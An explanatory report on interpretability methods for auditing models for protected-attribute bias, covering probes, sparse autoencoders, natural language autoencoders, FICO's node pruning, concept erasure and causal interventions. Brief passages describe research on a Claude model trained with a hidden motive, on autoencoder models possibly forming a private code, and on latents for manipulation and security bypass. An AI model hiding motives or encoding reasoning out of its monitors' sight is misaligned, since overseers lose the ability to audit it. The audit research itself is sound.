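To score the label, a language model reads new passages and uses the label to predict how active the latent will be on each one. The researcher then compares the predictions with the real values, for instance by calculating their correlation. The score depends heavily on the choice of passages. Suppose a latent's label is "text about nurses", but the latent really responds to women at work:

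| New passage | Predicted activation | Real activation |
|---|---|---|
| A woman nurse starts a night shift | 8 | 8 |
| A nurse and her patients | 8 | 7 |
| A recipe for soup | 0 | 0 |
| A football report | 0 | 0 |
| A male nurse changes a dressing | 8 | 0 |
| A woman teaches a chemistry class | 0 | 6 |

The label looks excellent on the first four passages, where the correlation is above 0.99, but the correlation falls to 0.42 on all six. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if the only evidence for it is selected activating examples. Stronger evidence requires unseen examples, including hard negatives, which are passages that resemble what the label describes but should not activate the latent. For an audit, the hard negatives should separate a protected attribute from whatever usually accompanies it, as the male nurse example does here.

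Templeton and colleagues tested this procedure on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. Claude 3 Opus wrote labels for 100 random latents and 100 random nodes and predicted their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents.

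Templeton and colleagues also asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activating passages matched the label for each of four chosen latents. The passages matched well when the latent was strongly active, but less well when it was weakly active. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. This is a concern for audits because, as they note, weaker activations of bias-related latents can correspond to subtler discrimination than the extreme passages that activate those latents most strongly.

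Researchers found latents in Claude for slurs, racism and sexism, and others for secrecy, manipulation and people biding their time before a betrayal. Another was active on discussions of gender imbalance in professions. When the researchers increased its activation and gave Claude a sentence about a nurse to complete, Claude favoured female pronouns and mentioned the history of nursing as women's work.

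Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of these latents, since a model that can represent lying isn't necessarily lying. Similarly, a latent that is active on text about women's jobs may not track the sex of the person who wrote a loan letter. To find out, the auditor would have to test the latent on loan letters from both men and women.

### Which SAEs are available in 2026

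Auditors of open models can often download a trained SAE. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes versions for the chat models. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it. *Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, covers every layer of seven Qwen models. Its SAEs have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents, far fewer than the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. They keep the 50 or 100 largest values for each token.

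In one example, a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen Team ranked the latents by how active they were on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese. An auditor could likewise start by ranking latents by how active they are on a letter rejecting a loan application, although a latent can be active without having affected the decision.

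Developers of closed models train their own SAEs. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes one trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its latents include ones for "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". A lender that uses a closed model through an online service normally gets only text answers, so it cannot run any of these searches itself.

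In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind's interpretability team says it has given fundamental work on SAEs and similar tools a lower priority, even as it releases a larger set of them.

### Natural language autoencoders

With an SAE, the auditor has to read and label the latents before learning much from them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips this step by describing an activation directly in words. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set it out as follows:

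1. The model under study reads a text. The researchers record its activation h for one token at one layer, and scale it to a length of 1.
2. A second model, the verbaliser, starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted in place of one of the tokens, and writes four or five short snippets.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer h came from. It reads the description, without seeing h or the original text, and produces an estimate ĥ.
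4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor together to make the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible on average.

The reconstructor learns to predict h from the description through supervised learning. The verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes descriptions like the most successful ones more likely.

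A low reconstruction error does not require readable descriptions. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

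They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄, and the reconstruction error averages 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Always guessing h̄ would give an FVE of 0. The summaries alone raised the NLAs' FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

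An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that a description has a 70% chance of mentioning a given attribute. If the direction for an applicant's sex accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out of every description lowers the FVE by at most 0.01. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) adds that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

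Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested the descriptions where they knew the answers. On five tests with Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They revealed traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results do not show that an auditor needs an NLA to find these traits.

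In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on blog posts by writers in three age groups and English essays by writers with nine native languages. They asked it to name the writer's age group or native language, using 32 wordings of the request. Qwen received either the text or a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight activations recorded while Qwen processed the text. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given the descriptions. Its activations therefore contained information about the writers that its answers from the text did not reliably reflect.

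This matters for an audit because age is a protected attribute and native language can be a proxy for national origin. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Qwen, was far more accurate when it read the texts directly. An auditor could use such a model to learn what the letters reveal, but this would not show what the lender's model represents.

NLAs can also reveal attributes that nobody thought to test. For example, an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found that the model had treated someone writing in English as a native Russian speaker. But NLA descriptions sometimes include invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across several tokens.

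NLAs are also limited by the compute they need. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token is impractical in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked better for fabricated passages, where the signal was present on many neighbouring tokens, than for a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of an answer. A lender that has lightly customised an open model may be able to avoid training a new NLA. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused existing NLAs on lightly customised models, and the reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

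### What each method can miss

A lender that probes its model only for race and sex will not learn whether the model also represents religion. Probing also requires texts from people whose group is known, which are hardest to collect for small groups and for traits that people rarely disclose.

SAEs avoid both problems but miss some concepts, especially rare ones. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. About 65% of that SAE's 34 million latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. They estimate that finding a latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working latents. A small ethnic group is therefore less likely to have its own latent than a large one, even if the model represents both.

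An attribute can also be spread over several latents. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a related problem, absorption, in which a specialised latent activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a latent for "women" might stay at zero on a letter from a female nurse because a latent for "female nurses" is active instead. An auditor who measured only the "women" latent would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the writer's sex.

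A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no fixed dictionary, and it can in principle describe information that is not stored along a direction. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, then had an AI agent try to discover the motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced terms connected with the motive, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

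Longer training can make an NLA less useful for some purposes. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became worse at identifying a book's historical period after the first 100 rounds, even as reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that the verbaliser may replace useful information with details that do more to reduce the reconstruction error. The descriptions stopped improving early at identifying age, possibly because Qwen's activations contain little more about it.

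Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can omit information for different reasons. Bazzani and Mossing used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. They found no improvement after early training and suggested that the activations might contain little information about this. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, comparing runs with and without the hint to establish whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations when the hint had been responsible, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. An auditor should therefore still train a probe for race even if a lender's NLA never mentions it.

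## The view that features separating protected groups should be removed

An auditor who finds a feature that behaves differently for two groups can recommend removing it. FICO removes such features from tabular networks, which it prunes until a person can interpret every hidden node. Language models have too many nodes for a person to interpret, so researchers use concept erasure, which removes a direction in the model's activations instead of a node.

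### The case for removal

Even if race is left out of a model's inputs, the model can still use it through proxies. According to FICO's *Artificial Intelligence Explained*, bias arises when such a proxy is more active for one group than for another. In its example, a model infers a person's income from the brand of their phone.

The network computes an applicant's score only from the activations of the hidden layer. If the activations as a whole have the same distribution in both groups, the scores do too, regardless of the weights that follow. If the distributions differ, the rest of the network can score the groups differently, even if it hardly does so today.

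The difference can also grow after the lender deploys the model. In the imaginary town, the node for "lives in the north and has an employment gap" is active for 42% of group A and 6% of group B. Suppose a factory closes, and the share of group A with an employment gap rises from 60% to 80%. The node is then active for 56% of group A (0.7 × 0.8), so the difference between the groups grows from 36 to 50 percentage points without any change in the model's weights. Removing the node in advance would have prevented this increase.

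### FICO's procedure

The pruning method comes from a FICO patent, Zoldi and Rahman's *System and Method for Generating Explainable Latent Features of Machine Learning Models* (2021). FICO's *Fighting Bias* adds a test of each node, which FICO calls a latent feature. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train a dense network, in which every input feeds every hidden node.
2. Add a penalty on the weights, so that most of the connections into each node shrink to zero.
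3. Keep every node that has only one or two inputs left.
4. For each node with more inputs, train a small new network to predict that node's activation from the same inputs, with the same penalty. Repeat until no node has more than two inputs.
5. Plot each node's activations separately for each protected group.
6. If the distributions for a node differ, forbid the network from combining that node's two inputs.
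7. Retrain, plot the new nodes, and repeat until none of them differs between the groups.

The penalty in step 2 changes the quantity that training minimises to

C = C₀ + (λ/p) Σ|w|

where C₀ is the prediction error, p is the number of records in each update, λ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over the weights. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount in each update. If that amount is 0.01, a weight of 2 loses 0.5% of its size and a weight of 0.02 loses half. Small weights therefore disappear unless they do enough to reduce the error.

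Zoldi and Rahman usually limit each node to two inputs because people struggle to visualise more than two dimensions. One node in their slides, *Ethical AI* (2019), combines the share of a person's credit accounts that have never been delinquent with the number of revolving accounts with a balance of at least $500. A credit analyst could judge whether that combination makes sense.

*Fighting Bias* illustrates steps 5 to 7 with a node called LF2, which combines inputs v1 and v4 and has different distributions for "blue people" and "orange people". After FICO forbids the pair and retrains, three simpler nodes replace LF2. Two have similar distributions in both groups, and the third does not, so its inputs go into the next round. The paper's plots of these distributions are schematic drawings, not measurements.

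FICO applied for a patent on the test in September 2021. Prosecution Insights' *Latent Feature Based Model Bias Mitigation in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which reproduces the US examiner's decision, describes how the software keeps one list of inputs that correlate with a protected attribute and another of combinations it may not use, and sorts each node's output into bins. In February 2026 the examiner rejected the main claims as obvious given earlier patents, though some narrower claims could succeed if FICO rewrote them. The examiner assessed novelty and did not rule on whether the test works. FICO still uses the two-input limit, and Nalborski (2025), in *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, bases a way of giving applicants reasons on it.

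### The census-income experiment

FICO tried the method on the Adult census data. Men make up 67% of the sample, and 31% of them earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the women. Black people are 10% of the population but 5% of the high earners.

FICO trained dense networks with and without race and gender as inputs, then pruned both. The dense network given race and gender used them, but its pruned version dropped them. The two pruned networks had similar nodes, although the original dense networks were very different. FICO hypothesizes that a dense network is "greedy" and uses everything available, while pruning keeps only the strongest relationships.

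FICO then skewed the training data further towards some of the protected classes. This time, the pruned network formed nodes whose activations differed by race and gender. FICO concludes that its method eliminates bias in most cases but cannot guarantee this when the data are very heavily biased.

This account comes from FICO, whose commercial software includes the method, according to its *Deep Dive*. FICO describes the pruned model's performance as very similar to the dense model's but gives no accuracy figures. It also doesn't report how far apart two distributions must be for a node to fail, how heavily it skewed the data, how many rounds of retraining it needed, or what happened to the fairness gap. FICO bases its conclusion about "most cases" on one public dataset, which is limited evidence for such a strong claim.

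Dropping the gender column is also weaker evidence than it seems, because another column in Adult records family relationships, with values that include "husband" and "wife". The penalty discourages extra weights, so pruning tends to drop a column that mostly repeats another one. The network could have dropped gender and kept a node that separates men from women almost as well.

An accurate model of these data is also likely to have nodes that differ between men and women. If its predictions match the real rates, its average prediction will be about 20 percentage points higher for men. If every node in the last layer had the same distribution for both groups, their average scores would be equal before the final conversion to probabilities. The gap could then come only from nodes combining differently in the two groups, which is possible but a less likely explanation for a gap this large.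 So if the pruned network performed as well as the dense one, it probably contained nodes that a strict version of FICO's test would reject.

### Nodes that pass separately but fail together

FICO's test examines one node at a time, while the argument for removal is about all the activations together. Suppose a lender's network has two nodes, each either 0 or 1. The score is their sum, and the lender rejects anyone who scores above 1.5.

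| Applicants | Node 1 | Node 2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of group A | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accept |
| Half of group A | 1 | 1 | 2 | Reject |
| Half of group B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Accept |
| Half of group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Accept |

Each node is active for exactly half of each group, so both nodes pass. Both groups also have an average score of 1. Yet the lender rejects half of group A and nobody in group B.

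Small differences can also add up. If 20 nodes each differ by 0.02 between the groups in the same direction, and each has a weight of 1, together they produce a gap of 0.40. The test may miss this, depending on its threshold, which FICO does not give.

### Differences that reflect real risk

A node may also differ between groups because it tracks something that predicts repayment in both. In a similar example from criminal justice in Zoldi and Rahman's slides, people raised by a single parent are twice as likely to be picked up, whatever their race, but the variable is three times as likely to flag Black people. Zoldi and Rahman treat it as a source of bias, although by their account it predicts equally well for everyone.

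In the imaginary town, suppose only people with both traits have a raised risk of default. A network with the combined node can give them a score of 1 and everybody else 0, which makes the gap between the groups' average scores 0.42 − 0.06 = 0.36. If the lender forbids the combination, the network can still use "lives in the north" and "has a gap" in separate nodes. The weights that come closest to the original scores, by least squares, are 0.39 and 0.53. Each trait is 40 percentage points more common in group A, so the new gap is

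0.39 × 0.40 + 0.53 × 0.40 = 0.37

The ban has left the gap between the groups almost unchanged and made the scores less accurate. Somebody with an employment gap who doesn't live in the north now scores 0.36 instead of 0, although their risk is no higher than the average for people who don't have both traits.

Both new nodes would also fail the test. Each has only one input, so the lender could not fix this by forbidding a combination of inputs. It would have to drop postcode and employment history entirely, and the model would then have no information about this risk.

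Losing accuracy is sometimes unavoidable. In the Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. If a model predicts a high income for 20% of each group, it must be wrong about at least 11% of the men and 9% of the women. These error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, and predicting a different share for both groups can't bring the total lower. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a general bound of this kind for methods that make a network's representations the same across groups.

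An alternative is to compare only people with the same outcome. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses a standard called equalized odds, which requires that a model's predictions not depend on group membership among people who share an outcome. A lender could adapt the node test by comparing the groups among people who repaid and then among people who defaulted. A node that tracked only real risk could pass this version of the test.

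FICO's claim that the procedure ends with "an unbiased model" is therefore too strong. A model passes if no single node differs much between the groups the auditor checked, but the lender could still approve those groups at different rates or make more errors about one of them. Zoldi and Rahman themselves treat unequal error rates as evidence of bias in their slides on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that had a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 24% for white ones. They also recommend testing the finished model on protected classes, which is better than relying on the nodes alone.

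### Removal as a precaution

FICO could accept most of these objections and still defend removal as a precaution. It already concedes that pruning cannot guarantee an unbiased model. FICO's *Trusted AI* points out that an auditor can at least isolate and test a node with two inputs, and FICO logs the nodes it removes so that others can review the decision.

FICO also keeps checking its models after deployment. In its *More Than an Audit Trail*, developers decide in advance how the nodes should behave and what should trigger an alert. They might expect two nodes to be active together 1% of the time and set limits of 0.5% and 1.2%. If the rate goes outside those limits, staff can investigate, disable a node (FICO calls this "cauterizing") or switch to a backup model.

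Checking nodes in pairs would catch the two-node example above if the lender checked each group separately. The nodes are active together for half of group A and never for group B, but an overall rate of 25% would hide this. A network with 50 nodes has only 1,225 pairs, so checking them all is practical. The auditor could also train an observer model on all the nodes together to look for larger combinations.

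Removing a node as a precaution is easiest to justify when the node contributes little to accuracy, since the lender then loses little. It is much harder to justify for a node like the one in the imaginary town, where the ban made the scores worse without reducing the gap.

### Concept erasure

In a transformer, an attribute may lie along a direction that involves thousands of nodes, so there is no pair of inputs to forbid. The simplest form of concept erasure removes the direction by subtracting the projection of each activation h onto it:

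h′ = h − ((h·d) / (d·d)) d

For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·d = 2 and d·d = 1. The new activation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and its product with d is 0. The product is also 0 for every other applicant, so a probe that uses d as its weights now gives everybody the same score.

After an auditor projects out one probe's direction, another probe may still separate the groups. Suppose the groups' averages differ by 1 on each of two nodes, and the auditor's probe uses only node 1. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves the difference on node 2, where a new probe can find it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) traces how researchers dealt with this problem. An early method, INLP, trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats with a new probe. This can take many rounds, and each round removes more of the activation.

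*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. A linear eraser therefore has to make those averages equal. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average score for a group is the score it would give to the group's average activation, so its average score is the same for every group. Individual scores may still vary, but the probe's loss is convex, so the average loss over a group's scores is at least as high as the loss at their average. Replacing every score with the common average, which amounts to a constant guess, therefore does at least as well.

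Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation across everyone. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part in directions where the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from h.

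The rescaling matters when nodes are correlated. Suppose two nodes each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the groups' averages differ only on node 1. Simple projection could set node 1 to its average for everyone, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces node 1 with the best linear estimate of it from node 2, a mean squared change of only 0.36 (1 − 0.8²). Because the groups have the same average on node 2, they now have the same average on node 1. Belrose and colleagues report that LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance on BERT, an early language model.

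### What a nonlinear probe can still find

The two-node example also shows the limits of LEACE. Both groups have an average activation of (0.5, 0.5), so the condition already holds and LEACE changes nothing. But the nodes are always equal in group A and always different in group B. A probe with two ReLU nodes of its own can compute

ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

which is 0 for everybody in group A and 1 for everybody in group B. The next layer of the lender's network could compute the same thing. Even the linear score h₁ + h₂, with a cut-off at 1.5, puts 75% of applicants in the right group if the groups are the same size. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about a probe's average loss and not the share of people it classifies correctly.

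The problem is common in real models. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) reports that after LEACE, a new nonlinear probe still beat the majority-class guess by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 39 combinations of language model and concept. Newer erasers, including MANCE's own, can bring such probes close to chance, but Avitan and colleagues note that they measured this with one kind of probe and that it is not a guarantee. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

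Simai and colleagues prove a guarantee against nonlinear probes, but it assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the protected attribute. They call this assumption idealised. It would fail for the lender, whose useful inputs include postcode and employment history. They also warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

Erasure also has the same difficulty with real differences in risk as FICO's test. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B default. A node has an average activation of m₁ among people who default and m₀ among people who repay, and these averages are the same in both groups. The node's overall average is then 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀ in group A and 0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀ in group B, a difference of

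0.2 × (m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if m₁ = m₀, meaning the node's average is the same for people who default and people who repay. An eraser that makes the groups' overall averages equal must therefore either remove the difference between defaulters and repayers or leave the groups with different averages among people with the same outcome.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved this for linear erasure in general and observed it in chest X-rays. After LEACE, the activations still revealed which patients had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper's alternative makes the average activations of patients with and without a tube equal within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. A lender could do the same with repayment in place of diagnosis, but the groups' overall averages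 would still differ, and FICO's test would still reject the nodes responsible.

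## The view that a feature matters only if the model uses it

Removing a feature can make a model less accurate, so many researchers would first check whether the model uses it. A probe can show that an applicant's race can be predicted from the activations, but not whether the rest of the network uses that information in a way that affects the lender's decisions. In the three-node network, for instance, the node that best separated the groups accounted for less than a quarter of the gap in their scores.

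A more extreme case is possible. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two nodes. The first is 1 for everybody in group A and 0 for everybody in group B, and the second counts missed payments:

score = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂

A probe on this layer would identify every applicant's group, yet changing h₁ would never change a score. FICO's test would reject h₁, but someone who thinks a feature matters only if the model uses it would leave it alone.

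### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, so it may succeed by learning the task rather than by reading information the network had already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same list and trained the probes to predict that instead. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

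Selectivity here is the difference between the two accuracies, and is unrelated to the measure of the same name in *ConceptTracer*. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes score almost the same on the real task, but the second could have memorised most of its answers.

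Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to identify.

For the lender, an auditor could randomly assign each postcode to a made-up group. If a probe predicts these groups nearly as well as it predicts race, it may only be detecting postcodes.

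*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in control tasks make an unnatural comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey. Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is in the activations, so auditors need a different experiment to find out whether the model uses it.

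### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties that probes could easily read in BERT's activations, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They removed each property with INLP, which trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats.

Any large edit can damage a model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. If this harms the model as much as removing the property does, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

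| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
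| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information harmed BERT's performance, but removing phrase boundaries did not, even though a probe could identify them with 83% to 85% accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is too few to establish much.

The result for grammatical relations is less convincing than the drop to 7.1% suggests. This version of BERT has 768 nodes per layer, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. To check for this problem, Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct value of the property again and retrained its later layers. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the edit must have removed other information too.

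Later removal methods are more precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with LEACE and mean projection, which projects out the directions between the groups' averages. With INLP, random removal did more harm than the real removal in two of three cases, which never happened with the other two methods. The paper recommends starting with mean projection because it takes less computation.

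### Race and sex in chest X-rays

An early test on protected attributes came from medicine. Researchers had found that a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays also encoded enough information to predict the patient's race, and they worried that the network might use race in its diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated the test and added comparisons. They froze each network, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race. The table gives the AUC for each group, where guessing would score 0.5.

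| Network under the new layer | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network was trained on photographs, not X-rays, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. Yet a probe could predict race from its activations as accurately as from the disease detector's. Even random weights preserved some of the signal in the image. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race.

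They then checked whether the directions that separated diseases also separated racial groups. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, but the output for fluid around the lungs was shifted slightly for Black patients. They warn that their plots could miss weak connections, and they did not remove race and measure the effect.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took activations from six models. For each of 24 attributes, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, then trained a new classifier on what remained to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia.

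| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUC) | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three attributes for a probe to read, yet it mattered at least twelve times as much as the others. About half of the variation in these falls in performance was explained by how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the patients' records. An auditor short of time might therefore start with the attributes most closely associated with the finding rather than those a probe reads best.

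This is good evidence that the classifiers did not need a linear signal for race, but weaker evidence that they did not use one. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, and it could have relied on something correlated with race instead. They also measured average accuracy, which might not change if using race helped some diagnoses and harmed others. A nonlinear probe could still predict race from the edited activations with an AUC of 0.91.

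Other researchers see more danger in the encoding itself. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* studies models that read X-rays and images of eyes and skin, and argues that encoding age, race and sex leads to fairness gaps. A correlation between the encoding and the gaps would not establish this, because the training data could cause both. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a better test that varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether the fairness measures change.

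### Testing use by intervention

An auditor can test whether a finished model uses a feature by changing the feature and leaving everything else alone. Ways to do this include ablation, steering and patching. Patching copies the feature's activation from one input into the model's processing of another. The two inputs should differ only in the property under test, like two loan letters that are identical except for "Mr" and "Mrs".

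The size of the change is the feature's indirect effect, meaning the part of the input's influence that passes through that feature. With ablation to zero, it is

effect = log p(answer) with the feature − log p(answer) with the feature set to zero

Suppose the lender's language model rejects a letter with probability 0.60, and this probability falls to 0.45 when the auditor sets a latent to zero. The latent's effect is log 0.60 − log 0.45 = 0.29. Since e^0.29 is about 1.33, the latent made rejection a third more likely. A negative effect would mean it made rejection less likely.

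In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use a more general definition that allows any number computed from the output in place of log p(answer), such as the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". They also subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.

Setting a feature to zero and patching it can give very different results. Suppose a node has an activation of 5.0 on a woman's letter and 4.8 on an otherwise identical letter from a man, and each unit adds 0.1 to the rejection score. Setting the node to zero lowers the woman's score by 0.5, while patching in the man's value lowers it by only 0.02. The node therefore contributes a lot to her score but very little to the difference between the two applicants' scores. Zero is a more natural baseline for an SAE latent because, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out,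 training leaves each latent at zero on most inputs.

Testing thousands of latents one by one is slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects all at once. They calculate how steeply the output changes with each latent and multiply that slope by the change in the latent's activation. The estimates were accurate in most of the small model they tested, but too low in the earliest layers.

Interventions like these confirm that a probe can rely on features the model makes little use of. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model. They ranked SAE latents by their alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

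Ablating 16 latents that were high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that were high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for 16 random ones. The 13% is partly a result of choosing latents that already seemed influential, but the 6% shows that the probe's weights are little guide to which latents the model uses. In a much smaller case, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that two-layer transformers encoded how deeply brackets were nested, although ablating this information had almost no effect.

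### Race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied these tests to race in medical text. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 and existing SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the middle layer. The texts were hospital discharge summaries for patients who had reported their race as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race, so a search for racial terms would have missed nearly all the notes.

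For each note, researchers recorded the highest activation of every latent and trained a sparse linear probe to predict race from these values. In both the 2B and 9B models, the latent with the largest weight was one for references to African-American ethnicity. On its own, this latent predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

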